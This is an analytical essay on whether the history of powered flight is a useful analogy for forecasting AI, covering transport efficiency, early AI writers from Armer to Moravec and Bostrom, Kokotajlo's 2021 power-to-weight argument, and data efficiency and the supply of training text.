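Dabiri's own figure for air transport, about 7 joules per kilogram per metre, equals 0.14 kg·m/J. It falls between the cargo and passenger rows, so it probably leaves out at least some of the plane's own weight. Cars do no better by this measure. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* gives a figure of about 30 joules per kilogram of passenger per metre, ten times the figure for walking.

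The Wright Flyer is arguably the right comparison for AI today, since both are early machines, but its rows in the table probably understate its efficiency. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Wright Flyer* (2020) uses the plane's ground speed into a strong wind, which was about a third of its airspeed, so its scores would roughly triple in still air. Even a 600-fold gap, though, is more than 300 times smaller than the 200,000-fold gap between the number of words a large language model learns from and the number a child does. If transport efficiency is the right counterpart to learning efficiency, flight is a precedent for overcoming a much smaller handicap than AI's.

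The gap in flight is also small for physical reasons, because birds and planes push against the same air and burn fuel with about the same energy per kilogram. MacKay thinks that airliners are already close to the limit of efficiency, and that the two main proposals for reducing drag would each save less than 10% of the energy. Nobody knows of an equivalent law that would keep the amount of data a model needs within a factor of ten, or a thousand, of what a child needs.

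The argument for using distance per joule is that the 200,000 figure compares total data, regardless of how much each learner ends up knowing. The equivalent for flight is energy per trip, regardless of load, and the 747 uses about 114,000 times as much as the albatross. By this measure, the 747 does have a handicap of similar size, and airlines willingly pay for the fuel. The two figures are close only by coincidence, however, since the 747 would use between 50 million and 290 million times as much energy as a monarch butterfly.

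This reading overlooks how much more work a 747 does per trip, carrying about 400 people and moving 40,000 times the albatross's mass. For a language model to be left with only a threefold inefficiency, as the 747 is, it would have to learn about 70,000 times as much as a child does. Models do learn far more languages, law and computer code than any twelve-year-old, but nobody has a unit of skill for measuring how much more. If a model's knowledge amounted to a thousand people's schooling, which is only a guess, the remaining gap would be 200-fold, within the range for the first Flyer and its pilot.

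A better way to separate size from inefficiency is to shrink the machine. This removes most of the gap in flight, since the Spirit of Butts' Farm goes about 15,000 times as far per joule as a 747 and the albatross only eight times farther still. For learning, the equivalent is to train a model on about as many words as a child encounters, as the BabyLM entrants do. That nearly closes the gap in grammar, but not in learning new tasks. The factor of 200,000 therefore probably reflects both a larger load, like the 747's passengers, and inefficiency on a scale that aeroplanes never had to overcome.

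Transport efficiency is the better match for sample efficiency, because both measure how much gets done for a given input. The analogy still supports the claim that a machine can surpass its natural counterpart while being less efficient, since one example is enough and the Wright Flyer's successors started out far less efficient than birds. But this comparison weakens any argument that a 200,000-fold gap in data is harmless because planes succeeded despite a similar gap.

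## Early uses in AI: Armer, Wilkes, Hayes and Ford

AI researchers compared their work to flight long before anyone used the comparison to defend inefficient learning. They were mostly answering the complaint that a machine can't be intelligent if it doesn't work like a person. Some critics ruled out machine intelligence by definition. Meszar wrote in a Bell Telephone journal in 1953 that if an automatic system can adequately reproduce a mental process, that process isn't thinking.

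### Abilities unlike a person's

Paul Armer, a computing researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, discussed such attitudes in a 1960 paper, *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines*, which the magazine *Datamation* published in 1963. Armer described intelligence as a space with many dimensions. People occupy one point in that space, and a machine can occupy another, ahead of people in some dimensions and behind them in others. Similarly, the Wrights' aeroplane could fly, although it couldn't land in a tree as a sparrow can.

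Flight supports Armer's conclusion well, but the picture of a space with many dimensions has two limits. "Better than people" has no meaning in such a space until somebody chooses which dimensions matter. Some points in the space are also impossible to reach, such as an airliner that carries 400 passengers and lands on a twig. The aeroplane shows that the bird's point isn't the only one that can be reached, but it doesn't show which others can be.

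Hayes and Ford used the same idea in 1995 to criticise AI researchers themselves, many of whom treated passing the Turing test as the goal of the field. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Hayes and Ford imagined an equivalent test for flight, which a machine would pass if nobody could distinguish it from a bird by watching how it flew. No aircraft would pass, and an engineer who tried to build one that did would waste effort on disguising it as a bird. As a real example of such disguise, they cited a program that won the Loebner competition, a contest based on Turing's test. The program sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected it at human typing speed.

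Aeroplanes can fly at three times the speed of sound, but Hayes and Ford doubted that one would ever scoop a swimming fish out of the sea. They expected AI to be just as uneven, and thought that human conversation might always be beyond it. They didn't think this would be a failure, because the aim was to build machines that extend people's abilities, and they thought a program with exactly human abilities would be nearly useless.

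Flight is a good argument for dropping imitation as the final goal, but a weaker one for avoiding imitation along the way. The language models behind today's fluent chatbots learned to converse largely by predicting text that people had written. This method imitates human behaviour, though not the human brain, and it has been a very productive way to train a machine. Hayes and Ford did allow that copying made sense early on, when nobody knew how birds flew, because copying everything was a way to find out which parts were essential.

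### Should engineers study animals?

Several writers drew a lesson about research methods. One of the groups of researchers that Armer described studied information processing in its own right. Its reason was the failure of flapping machines, which suggested that researchers might learn more from the general problem of handling information than from the way people handle it.

*Time Is* (Campaigne, 1964) lists Armer's paper in its bibliography and makes a similar argument. Campaigne, a mathematician at the US National Security Agency, compared AI research to two teams digging a tunnel from opposite ends without knowing whether they were heading towards each other. One team starts from what people can do, the other from what machines can do. He preferred to start from the machine and find out what limited it. In flight, he said, the decisive parts were the propeller and the internal combustion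 engine, which came from people more interested in engines than in birds.

That is right about thrust, but it leaves out balance, where the Wrights' solution resembled a buzzard's.

Maurice Wilkes, a British computer pioneer, gave a stronger warning against copying animals in his 1967 Turing lecture, an annual address by the winner of computing's best-known prize. In the lecture, *Computers Then and Now* (Wilkes, 1967), he said that engineers who had drawn inspiration from the way animals work had "usually been misled", and offered flapping machines as a very clear illustration. He argued that animals and machines are made from different materials and on different principles.

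Wilkes was discussing factory machines that assemble components, though later writers sometimes treat such remarks as a general verdict on AI. He expected rows of these machines along a computer-controlled assembly belt. They would look more like machine tools than fingers and thumbs, and would rely heavily on feedback from sensors. This was a good forecast for much of manufacturing. Most factory robots hold a simple gripper or a tool such as a welding torch, though many carry it on a jointed arm.

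However, "usually misled" is too strong as a rule about animals, since Lilienthal took his curved wing from birds as well as his beating wing-tips.

AI textbooks have passed on a tidier version of the analogy. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a standard introduction to the subject, Russell and Norvig use flight to explain why researchers have put little effort into passing the Turing test. They write that the quest for artificial flight succeeded when the Wrights and others "stopped imitating birds" and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics, and that no engineering text defines its goal as making machines that fly "so exactly like pigeons that they can fool even other ..." They conclude that studying the principles of intelligence matters more than duplicating an example of it. The pigeon joke illustrates that point fairly, but their history omits what the Wrights took from birds.

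*A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, a section of an online textbook by Poole and Mackworth, explains how studying nature can mislead people. A researcher who dissects birds, bats and insects, and assumes that any flying thing must have the features they share, will wrongly conclude that flapping is necessary because all of them flap. Poole and Mackworth suggest instead guessing at the principles of flight and building something that embodies them, whether or not it resembles an animal.

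But the same list would also include wings, which every aeroplane has. The dissector would be wrong about flapping but right about the need for a surface that generates lift, and the list alone wouldn't show which features are necessary. Researchers who study intelligence are in a worse position because they have only one species with human-level ability to examine. People learn from fairly few examples, but the comparison with aeroplanes can't show whether this is like flapping, which a machine can do without, or like having wings.

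Hayes and Ford thought that a science of general principles would resolve this. In their analogy, psychology corresponds to the study of natural flight, AI to aeronautical engineering, and computer science to aerodynamics. They argued that the principles of computation apply equally to nervous systems and electronic machines, just as the same laws govern airflow over feathered and metal wings. But computer scientists can't yet predict a program's skill from its design the way engineers use aerodynamics to predict a wing's lift.

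AI's record also counts against ignoring animals. In *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that greatly exceed human intelligence, Bostrom (2014) noted that the brain inspired neural networks and that theories of animal psychology helped to motivate reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Today's language models use both techniques. Bostrom declined to say whether machine intelligence would turn out like flight, which people achieved by artificial means, or like combustion, which they first mastered by copying natural fires. He also allowed for a hybrid that used some insights from the brain without closely resembling one. The term "hybrid" better describes the Wrights' aeroplane, and arguably language models too.

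### From imitation to raw power

Wilkes does argue in his lecture that inefficiency needn't matter, but his example is programming languages, not flight. In the early 1950s programmers argued about whether to write instructions in the machine's own numerical code or in a more readable language that a program would translate. The serious objections to translation were that translated programs ran more slowly and, worse at the time, took up more memory, so the same job needed a bigger computer. Wilkes said that these objections were valid but had not proved decisive. People paid for the bigger computers because the languages saved so much human effort.

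He told a similar story about memory. Many early computers stored numbers as pulses of sound travelling through a tube of mercury, and a program had to wait for the right number to come round. Programmers became skilled at placing numbers to shorten the wait. Wilkes's group at Cambridge refused to do this because he expected that computers would eventually have memories that could reach any item at once. The skill became useless when such memories arrived.

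Hans Moravec, then a Stanford student working on computer vision, used flight to make a similar argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), an essay he wrote in 1976 and later revised. He agreed that birds, bats and insects had shown flight to be possible, but he focused on engine power. Flight is "heartbreakingly difficult" with too little power for the weight, he wrote, whereas with enough power a shingle will fly. He thought engineers refine their treatment of lift and turbulence best after some experience with poor aeroplanes. He argued that AI researchers were likewise wasting their time looking for economical methods on slow machines, when faster ones would let them try crude methods and improve on those.

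Moravec estimated how much faster the machines had to be. He judged that human vision does the equivalent of 10,000 simple operations a second, each on a whole image of a million pixels. One such operation, for example subtracting the average brightness of the surroundings from each point, took 160 seconds on the PDP-10, the standard computer for AI research:

10,000 operations per second × 160 seconds per operation = 1.6 million

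So the PDP-10 was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec allowed roughly a factor of ten for operations that a computer could skip, which left the machine about 100,000 times too slow for vision alone. He thought electronics could close a million-fold gap in ten years, and that machines might match people within the next decade.

*Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence"* (1976), an early response to a paper by Moravec, disputes both that more computing power is enough for AI and that it is needed. It survives in a file marked with the initials of John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name and led the Stanford laboratory. It grants that the shortest path to AI might well include a million-fold increase in computing power. But it sees no guarantee that the ideas of 1976 would be enough even with a billion-fold increase, and it suggests that the computers of the time could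 reach human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough. It also rejects as "simply false" Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known.

The best of these objections uses Moravec's own figures. If the eye handles ten images a second, each image needs 1,000 operations:

1,000 operations × 160 seconds = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours

A newer model of the computer would take about nine hours. According to the comments, Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If slowness were the only obstacle, he could have left the machine running overnight and shown that it understood one picture. This is a good test of any claim that computers lack only speed, because a slow computer can still give the right answer late. Moravec still kept the sentence about known brute-force solutions in the 1978 version.

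The general idea has held up better than the forecast, since computers did not match people in the 1980s. They now recognise objects in photographs very well, on machines far more than a million times as fast as a PDP-10. This took better ideas as well as more power, because the computers rely on methods of training neural networks that researchers mostly developed or made practical after 1976.

Although Campaigne was interested in engines, he had also denied that speed would be enough. He assumed that chess has 10¹²⁰ positions and that only a millionth of them matter. A computer examining a million of those a second would still need about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ years, so he called for better software. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 combined great speed with ways of ignoring nearly all of the positions.

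### Bostrom's reply to Moravec

In 1976 Moravec argued that examples of natural intelligence should give "great confidence" that people can achieve the same "in short order", and Bostrom quotes this wording. By 1978 Moravec had replaced "in short order" with a time span like that of other technological accomplishments, which is vaguer and easier to defend.

Bostrom accepts that engineers have matched evolution at flight, sonar, magnetic navigation and chemical weapons. But he also lists cases where they lag far behind, including self-repair, immune defence and the growth of a body into its shape. Starting from those cases would lead to a gloomier forecast. At best, he argues, the evolution of intelligence sets an upper limit on how hard intelligence is to design, and that limit could lie far above what engineers can now do.

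Even the upper limit is uncertain, because anyone who wonders how easily intelligence evolves must live on a planet where it did. If intelligent life arises on only one planet in 10³⁰, its inhabitants will still find that it arose on theirs. This is less of a worry for flight, which evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, so it can't have depended on one enormous stroke of luck. Moravec had tried to make a similar argument about intelligence, pointing to clever octopuses and crows whose brains evolved largely apart from those of mammals. Bostrom agrees that such cases help somewhat. But they are better evidence that octopus-level intelligence evolves easily than that the intelligence needed for engineering does, since only one lineage has produced engineers.

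Flight, as a single success, therefore supports Bostrom's cautious conclusion much better than Moravec's confident one.

### The extra step to data

None of these arguments concerns how much data a learner needs. That question would have seemed odd in 1960, because most AI programs followed rules that people had written for them. Hayes and Ford called birds "incredibly efficient" fliers, but as a reason for engineers to keep studying them. Moravec was willing to accept inefficient computing, but he didn't discuss a machine that needed 200,000 childhoods' worth of words.

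Even if a machine need not work like a brain, it takes an extra premise to conclude that it need not learn from as little experience as a brain does. An engineer can replace flapping wings with a propeller, which may cost less. But giving up sample efficiency means supplying more experience or a substitute for it. The later argument therefore assumes that developers can get enough of one or the other, and that adding more will keep improving the machine's skill until it surpasses people.

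Moravec's version made the equivalent assumption about computing power, which was fairly safe because factories could keep making faster computers, but data are harder to produce. A chess program can play itself millions of times, but nobody can stage a million financial crises for a program to learn from. BabyLM entries that used more computation got better results, which suggests that computing power may replace some of the missing experience, though how much differs from task to task.

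In Armer's terms, the speed of learning is one more dimension of the space. The later argument works only if there are reachable points that are low on that dimension and high on the skills people care about. There may be no such points for skills with few examples to learn from. Kokotajlo, whose essay did most to tie the analogy to forecasting, lists the brain's efficiency in its subtitle alongside its complexity and mysteriousness. The older argument against imitation is a fair reply to worries about complexity and mystery, because an engineer may find a simpler mechanism that does the same job. It isn't enough to answer the worry about efficiency, and Kokotajlo turns, as Moravec did, to the power of engines.

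## Kokotajlo's 2021 argument from engine power

Kokotajlo published the essay in January 2021, when he estimated that the largest neural network was a thousandth the size of a human brain. The essay addressed a dispute over when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many people thought it was far off because the brain is complex, mysterious and efficient. Kokotajlo thinks these facts are almost no evidence about when it will arrive, and he uses flight to explain why.

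### The same conversation twice

The essay opens with a two-column dialogue between "Shorty", who expects a breakthrough soon, and "Longs", who expects a long wait. In one column they discuss AI, and in the other they use nearly the same words to discuss flying machines in the late 1800s.

Shorty first says that brains are giant neural networks, so giant artificial networks might match them. Longs replies that brains probably don't learn by backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts an artificial network's numbers to reduce its errors. Longs adds that chemistry inside and around the neurons may also matter, and that brains can reassign healthy tissue after an injury. In the flight column, Longs says that birds flap, that the air seeping between their feathers may matter, and that they regrow damaged parts. A friend of Kokotajlo's supplied the AI objections after reading a draft, and Kokotajlo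 wrote the flight objections to match.

Shorty then names the power-to-weight ratio, the power of an engine or muscle divided by its mass, as the key variable for flight. Once engines beat bird muscle on this ratio, Shorty says, a flying machine should be possible in principle, and the details shouldn't take more than a few years. For AI, the key variables are the size of the network and how long it trains. The matching milestone is enough computing power to train a network as big as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime.

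Longs doubts that anyone knows the key variables. Brains learn from less data than machines do, and nobody knows how. Similarly, nobody in the 1800s knew how birds soared without flapping or steered without crashing. Longs adds that evolution took billions of generations to work out the "details", and that engineers might have to repeat much of that search.

The flight column is persuasive partly because the reader knows that powered flight succeeded. Longs was also partly right, since Wilbur Wright told his audience in 1901 that balance and steering were the main unsolved problem, but Longs was wrong to expect the problem to last.

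### The graph

Before looking up any figures, Kokotajlo guessed that engines' power-to-weight ratio had determined when people first flew. Halfway through the first draft, he checked and found that the Wrights' engine had a ratio close to that of bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines, mainly from before 1910. The resulting graph shows engines improving over time and people first flying at about the point where engines matched birds.

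The data are rough. Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many engines. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, which understates the engine's power for its weight. The bar for birds comes from a single species, though Kokotajlo thinks doubling or halving it would make little difference. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not in which decade.

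### Three sources of power

The case of Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, is a good test of this conclusion. In the same year, he had a much better engine than the Wrights. His assistant Charles Manly developed it to produce about 52 horsepower, and it weighed about 207 pounds with its cooling water and accessories. The Wrights' engine produced 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds.

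| Source of power | Power | Mass | Watts per kilogram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wright engine, 1903 | 12 hp | 82 kg | 110 |
| Langley's engine, 1903 | 52 hp | 94 kg | 410 |
| Bird flight muscle, steady flight | varies | varies | roughly 50–150 |
| Bird flight muscle, a quail's take-off | varies | varies | up to about 400 |

The graph's central claim is correct, because the Wright engine's power-to-weight ratio falls within the range for birds in steady flight. But Langley's engine had a ratio nearly four times as high, and his aircraft failed.

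A short calculation shows what extra power can do. In level flight, the power an aeroplane needs is its weight times its speed, divided by its lift-to-drag ratio and by the fraction of engine power that the propellers put to use. The Flyer and its pilot weighed about 3,330 newtons and flew at 13.7 metres per second, with propellers that used 66% of the engine's 8,950 watts. To stay up, it needed a lift-to-drag ratio of at least:

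3,330 N × 13.7 m/s ÷ (8,950 W × 0.66) ≈ 7.7

Langley's machine weighed about the same with its pilot. If his propellers used 50% of the engine's power, then at the same speed it needed a ratio of only:

3,330 N × 13.7 m/s ÷ (38,800 W × 0.50) ≈ 2.4

Shorty is therefore right that a stronger engine makes the problem easier. With Langley's engine, a builder could succeed with wings about a third as good. Kokotajlo claims that more power makes it easier to find some design that works, not that it would fix a particular bad design, such as Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine.

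The formula has no term for balance, though, or for the strength of the frame.

### Why Langley's aircraft failed

Langley launched the machine by catapult from a houseboat on the Potomac River, with Manly aboard. It plunged straight into the water on 7 October 1903, and on 8 December it broke up as it left the catapult. Manly survived both crashes, and the Wrights flew nine days after the second.

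Langley blamed the launching gear for snagging the machine, but later historians have put more of the blame on a weak frame. Langley had worked up from small, steam-powered models without pilots, which flew more than half a mile in 1896. But an exact copy four times as long, wide and deep has 16 times the wing area and 64 times the weight. A builder who enlarges a model therefore has to make the frame much lighter for its size, yet still strong enough to hold together.

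The machine might have failed even with a strong frame. Manly had never flown, whereas the Wrights had made nearly 1,000 glides the previous autumn. He could move the tail but had nothing like wing warping to level the wings, so he relied on setting them in a shallow V, a design the Wrights had rejected. In 1914 the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss altered the machine and got it briefly off the water. The Smithsonian presented this as proof that the original could have flown, but withdrew the claim in 1942.

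Two earlier builders also had plenty of power. Clément Ader's steam-driven Éole made an uncontrolled hop of about 50 metres in France in 1890. Hiram Maxim's 8,000-pound machine, which Wilbur mentioned in his lecture, broke loose from its guide rails in 1894 (Wilbur gave the year as 1893). The next table shows each engine's power divided by the mass of the whole machine, including the people on board.

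| Machine | Engine power | Loaded mass | Watts per kilogram | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ader's Éole, 1890 | about 20 hp | about 300 kg | 50 | Uncontrolled hop |
| Maxim's machine, 1894 | about 360 hp | about 3,600 kg | 75 | Lifted, then crashed |
| Langley's machine, 1903 | 52 hp | about 340 kg | 115 | Fell into the river twice |
| Wright Flyer, 1903 | 12 hp | about 340 kg | 26 | Four controlled flights |

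The only machine of the four to make a sustained, controlled flight had the least power for its weight.

Flight also has no fixed minimum power requirement. In 1979 a cyclist pedalled the Gossamer Albatross across the English Channel. He produced about a quarter of a kilowatt to move about 100 kilograms, or 2.5 watts per kilogram, a tenth of the Flyer's figure. Good design made up for the very weak engine, since the aircraft was extremely light and flew slowly on long wings. Matching bird muscle was therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for flight.

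Even so, the claim about the decade holds up fairly well. In November 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres near Paris with a 50-horsepower engine and crude controls. Without the Wrights, somebody else would probably have flown within a few years of 1903, though learning to turn and land safely might have taken longer.

### Was control just a detail?

One reader of the essay suggested adding control to the list of key variables, since controlling the hot gas has been a main obstacle in nuclear fusion. Kokotajlo replied that a similar argument about flight would have sounded convincing but been totally wrong. He said that people solved control only after the other variables were in place, and then very quickly, and that control gets easier as engines get more powerful.

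The dates contradict part of this reply. The Wrights tested wing warping on a kite in 1899 and had a controllable glider by autumn 1902, before they had built an engine. Engine power therefore didn't solve the problem of control, though it may have given builders a reason to work on it. Cayley's and Lilienthal's gliders had no engines either, so people could have worked on control decades earlier.

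But the reply is right that control proved easier than Longs would have expected. The Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle business, solved most of it in about three years.

Kokotajlo illustrated his claim that more power makes control easier with a flawed example. He suggested that with engines 100 times as powerful for their weight, a builder could use a U-shaped craft with its weight slung low, a rotor on each tip and a small propeller for steering. Readers pointed out that the low weight wouldn't keep the craft level. The belief that it would is known as the pendulum rocket fallacy. A pendulum returns to the vertical because it hangs from a fixed point, but a rotor craft has no such point, and when it tilts, its rotors' thrust tilts with it. Gravity acts through the centre of mass, so it can't turn the craft upright.

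Kokotajlo added a correction to the text. In a later review, he still endorsed the essay and said he still marvelled at how well his guess about power-to-weight had turned out. He mainly regretted the rotor craft example, because it contradicted the point he wanted it to illustrate.

Today's small hobby drones come close to the machine he had in mind. They have four fixed rotors, powerful motors and hardly any moving parts. They stay level because sensors measure every tilt and a computer adjusts the speed of each rotor many times a second. Plentiful power made a very simple aircraft possible, but only once engineers had cheap electronics to control it.

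For AI, the equivalent of Langley's failure would be a network as large as a brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime, that still lacks some ability that more computing power doesn't supply. The history of flight gives some reason to hope that other people will find out how to supply it within years, but no reason to expect that the network's size will lead them to the answer.

### How much one success can show

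Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence for his milestone, but says it would be strong evidence for an early date if flight turned out to be typical of inventions with a counterpart in nature.

We can put a rough number on "weak". Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking that the fraction of technologies that arrive within a few years of parity with nature is equally likely to be anything from zero to one. The forecaster's expected fraction is then a half, and one success raises it to two-thirds. Even that increase is too large, because writers choose flight knowing that it succeeded.

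Kokotajlo deserves some credit for naming the variable before he saw the data. One critic objected that a claim doesn't become a prediction just because its author didn't look up the answer first. A defender of the essay agreed that a forecast made in 1890 would have been far more impressive, but thought it still mattered that a fitting case took so little searching to find. His guess is better evidence than a pattern found by trying dozens of variables, but he already knew that the Wrights had flown in 1903 and roughly how engines had developed.

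The date when aircraft matched birds also depends on the measure. Flight muscle makes up about a fifth of a typical bird's body, so in steady flight the whole bird produces about 10 to 30 watts per kilogram. By that measure, Ader's aircraft had passed birds by 1890, 13 years before anyone flew under control. Comparing engines with muscle puts parity much closer to 1903, if the Wrights' engine is the one compared. Someone forecasting in 1890 would have had no obvious way to choose between these measures.

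Choosing the key variables is much harder for forecasters of AI. In footnotes to his essay, Kokotajlo admits that he doesn't explain why size and training time should be the key variables, and that he deliberately leaves the meaning of both vague. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, made a more detailed attempt. She used several biological quantities as guides to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors*, her report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

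Her guides gave very different answers. Her middle estimates for the methods of 2020, as listed by a participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, an online discussion from December 2025, run from about 10²⁸ operations, based on one human lifetime, to about 10⁴¹, based on the whole of evolution. If developers multiplied their computation by ten every two years, they would take 26 years to get from the lower figure to the higher one. The range for bird muscle, from the lowest figure for steady flight to a quail's take-off, is only about a factor of eight.

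Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who started the discussion, thinks the whole approach is unsound. Kokotajlo had put his own inputs into Cotra's framework and got a date around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method can yield either 2030 or 2050, Kokotajlo did not "admit that the intuition comes first". Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, but he accepted that they still played a central role. The exchange suggests that the framework is better at showing what a forecast depends on than at supplying a date. It may still be useful. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) says that the assumptions in Cotra's report mostly held up against its critics, but that its central date in the 2050s is no longer plausible.

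One of Cotra's defenders in the same discussion said he would trust comparisons with nature much more if researchers chose their measures in advance, added many more cases, and checked whether the gap between natural and artificial designs was similar across fields in, say, 1950 and 2000. He also wanted a theory of why such a gap should exist. Kokotajlo's graph covers one field and one crossing, so it meets none of these conditions, though it would be a reasonable first entry in such a study.

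Another reader objected, as Bostrom might have, that flight evolved several times but human-level intelligence only once. This counts somewhat against the forecasting claim, although a trait can also be rare because it seldom gives a net advantage, and a large brain needs a lot of energy.

### Why evolution would produce a complicated brain anyway

The rest of the essay relies much less on engines. Kokotajlo asks the reader to suppose that transformative AI needs only a simple network ten times the size of his brain, trained for ten times as long. He thinks his brain would look no different if this were true, because evolution would have had good reasons to produce a complicated, efficient brain even if a large, crude one could do the same things.

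The clearest reason is that a larger brain needs more energy. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so one ten times as large would use about 200, roughly twice what the whole body uses at rest. It would also be hard to carry and even harder to give birth to. An animal therefore does better with clever shortcuts in a small brain, but an AI developer can build a larger data centre instead.

A longer childhood gives predators more time to eat a young animal, so evolution tends to favour instincts over behaviour that has to be learned. For the same reason, evolution would have favoured learning from few examples, whether or not high competence requires it.

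Evolution also needs little extra searching to find small improvements, because it tests millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway. Kokotajlo suggests that most of the brain's complexity may serve to steer an animal toward behaviour that evolution favours, rather than to make it more capable. A capable animal with no built-in drives might never reproduce. He adds that evolved things tend to baffle people even when a simple machine can do the same job. For example, aeroplanes were already flying while much about birds remained unexplained.

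These reasons make a good case that the brain's complexity is weak evidence that intelligence requires a complicated design. Suppose the brain would certainly be complicated if intelligence required complexity, and would have a 90% chance of being complicated even if a crude design would work. Seeing a complicated brain then favours the view that intelligence requires complexity by a ratio of only 1 to 0.9. The 90% is a guess, but the reasons above suggest that it should be high.

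The argument is weaker against someone who starts from what machines fail to do. If an artificial network lacks some feature of the brain and also fails at a task, the failure is still evidence, however the brain came to have that feature. Kokotajlo's reasoning explains why people learn from so little data, but it doesn't explain why machines need so much or show what they will fail to do as a result.

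### The argument from property X

Kokotajlo objects to a general pattern of argument in which people point to some property X of the brain that seems important to how the brain works. They reason that because nobody knows how to give an AI that property, and evolution took a long time to produce it, transformative AI is not near.

He calls this bogus because there would be many such properties even if transformative AI were only a few years away. A critic can always find another one, so finding one shows very little. To make the argument sound, the critic has to show two things:

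1. Transformative AI probably needs X.
2. Engineers won't find a way to provide X fairly soon after networks reach the required size and training time.

Flapping fails the first test because aeroplanes never needed it. Control passes the first test because aeroplanes did need it, but fails the second because the Wrights found it quickly. Kokotajlo expects engineers looking for a missing property to have three advantages. They can search among designs more efficiently than evolution did, they can make the search easier by making the system larger and training it more, and they can borrow ideas from biology.

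These conditions are fair to ask of anyone who predicts a long delay, but too demanding for someone who is merely unsure. The chance that X is both necessary and hard to find is a reason to spread a forecast over more years, even if nobody can prove either point. Shorty has to meet a similar standard by showing that everything necessary either comes with size and training or is easy to add.

### Data efficiency as the test case

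Kokotajlo takes data efficiency, his term for sample efficiency, as an example of a property that might pass both tests. He starts with a bad version of the argument: people learn from far less data than AI does, and a person who learned as slowly as an AI would be severely disabled, so transformative AI is not near. He answers that planes succeeded despite being wasteful. By AI Impacts' figures, though, a Boeing 747's handicap per kilogram is small, so the comparison doesn't show how large a handicap a machine can have and still succeed.

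He then builds a better version, inspired by an argument of Cotra's. According to this version, some useful jobs, such as answering calls or driving trucks, come with plenty of data, but AI that did only those jobs wouldn't transform the world. Transformative AI would have to manage companies, lead armies, design new chips or write papers on the theory of AI. An AI that learned slowly in one of these jobs would make many damaging mistakes, and by the time it had enough experience, the world might have changed so much that its skills were out of date.

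The second half of the argument is that machines won't learn as efficiently as people for decades. Researchers have tried for decades to achieve this without success. Larger networks learn more from each example, but if the trend continues, they will still lag behind people after growing by a few orders of magnitude. Using computers to search for a better learning method could take far more computing power than those larger networks would, judging by how long evolution needed. There is also no obvious reason why efficient learning should require a network as large as a brain, so if researchers can't get small networks to learn efficiently, they shouldn't expect to succeed with large ones.

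Cotra separated tasks by their horizon, roughly how long a model has to act before it becomes clear whether a change in its behaviour was an improvement. Her middle estimates in the 2025 discussion rise from about 10³¹ operations for a short horizon to 3 × 10³⁴ for a medium one and 10³⁸ for a long one. Slow feedback could therefore multiply the computation needed for training by ten million.

Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but says he doesn't yet accept it. He made up its claims without checking them, choosing ones that would persuade him if true, and some looked false to him. He also suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines needed a bird's energy efficiency or its control. Either argument would have failed, because efficiency was less necessary, and control less difficult, than the argument required.

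Control is the better of these two comparisons because it concerns a skill that machines needed. The Wrights progressed quickly on it because they could practise cheaply on gliders, in flights lasting seconds. Researchers who want machines to learn from less data can also run cheap experiments. For example, later in 2021 a program called EfficientZero beat the average human score across a set of Atari video games after about two hours of play on each. This counts against the claim that small systems can't learn efficiently. But running a company, unlike playing a video game, doesn't provide a quick score or a chance to start again.

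Developers could partly address the worry about outdated skills by copying a trained program, an option the bird analogy doesn't suggest. If a person needs 20 years to become a good manager and an AI needs 1,000 times as much experience, the AI needs 20,000 years of it. Running 20,000 copies could provide that experience in one year if they pooled what they learned, but 20,000 companies would have to accept a beginner as manager.

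Copying therefore deals with the delay much better than with the expensive mistakes. To avoid the mistakes, the program would have to learn most of what it needs from safer sources, such as simulations or what managers have written. Whether it can learn enough of the skill this way is an empirical question, and language models are a much better test of it than aeroplanes.

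## Fuel, runways and narrowness: where aircraft and AI may differ

A company that trains a language model on managers' writing depends on managers to produce it. Aeroplanes also depend on other people's work, since they burn fuel that others extract, refine and deliver, whereas an albatross catches its own food. A sceptic can therefore say that aviation never matched birds at finding energy, but left that work to the oil industry.

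### Fuel

The obvious reply is that it doesn't matter who finds the fuel, provided there is enough of it. For language models, the objection then depends on how much text is available. The 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates the usable stock of public, human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This estimate excludes text too poor for training and allows for models training on good text several times. The paper's 80% interval for when developers would be using the whole stock is 2026 to 2032.

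DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about a ninth of that stock. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion in 2024. If training sets keep growing at the rate between those two models, a factor of 2.2 in two years, a training set will reach 300 trillion tokens in about 2032. This is a crude estimate because it rests on two models, and many companies keep their figures secret.

The date also depends on how developers divide their computing power. For a given amount of it, a model learns best from about 20 tokens per parameter (one of the network's adjustable numbers). But a smaller model that has read more text is cheaper to run, so developers often go well past 20. For the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the ratio was:

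15 trillion tokens ÷ 70 billion parameters ≈ 214 tokens per parameter

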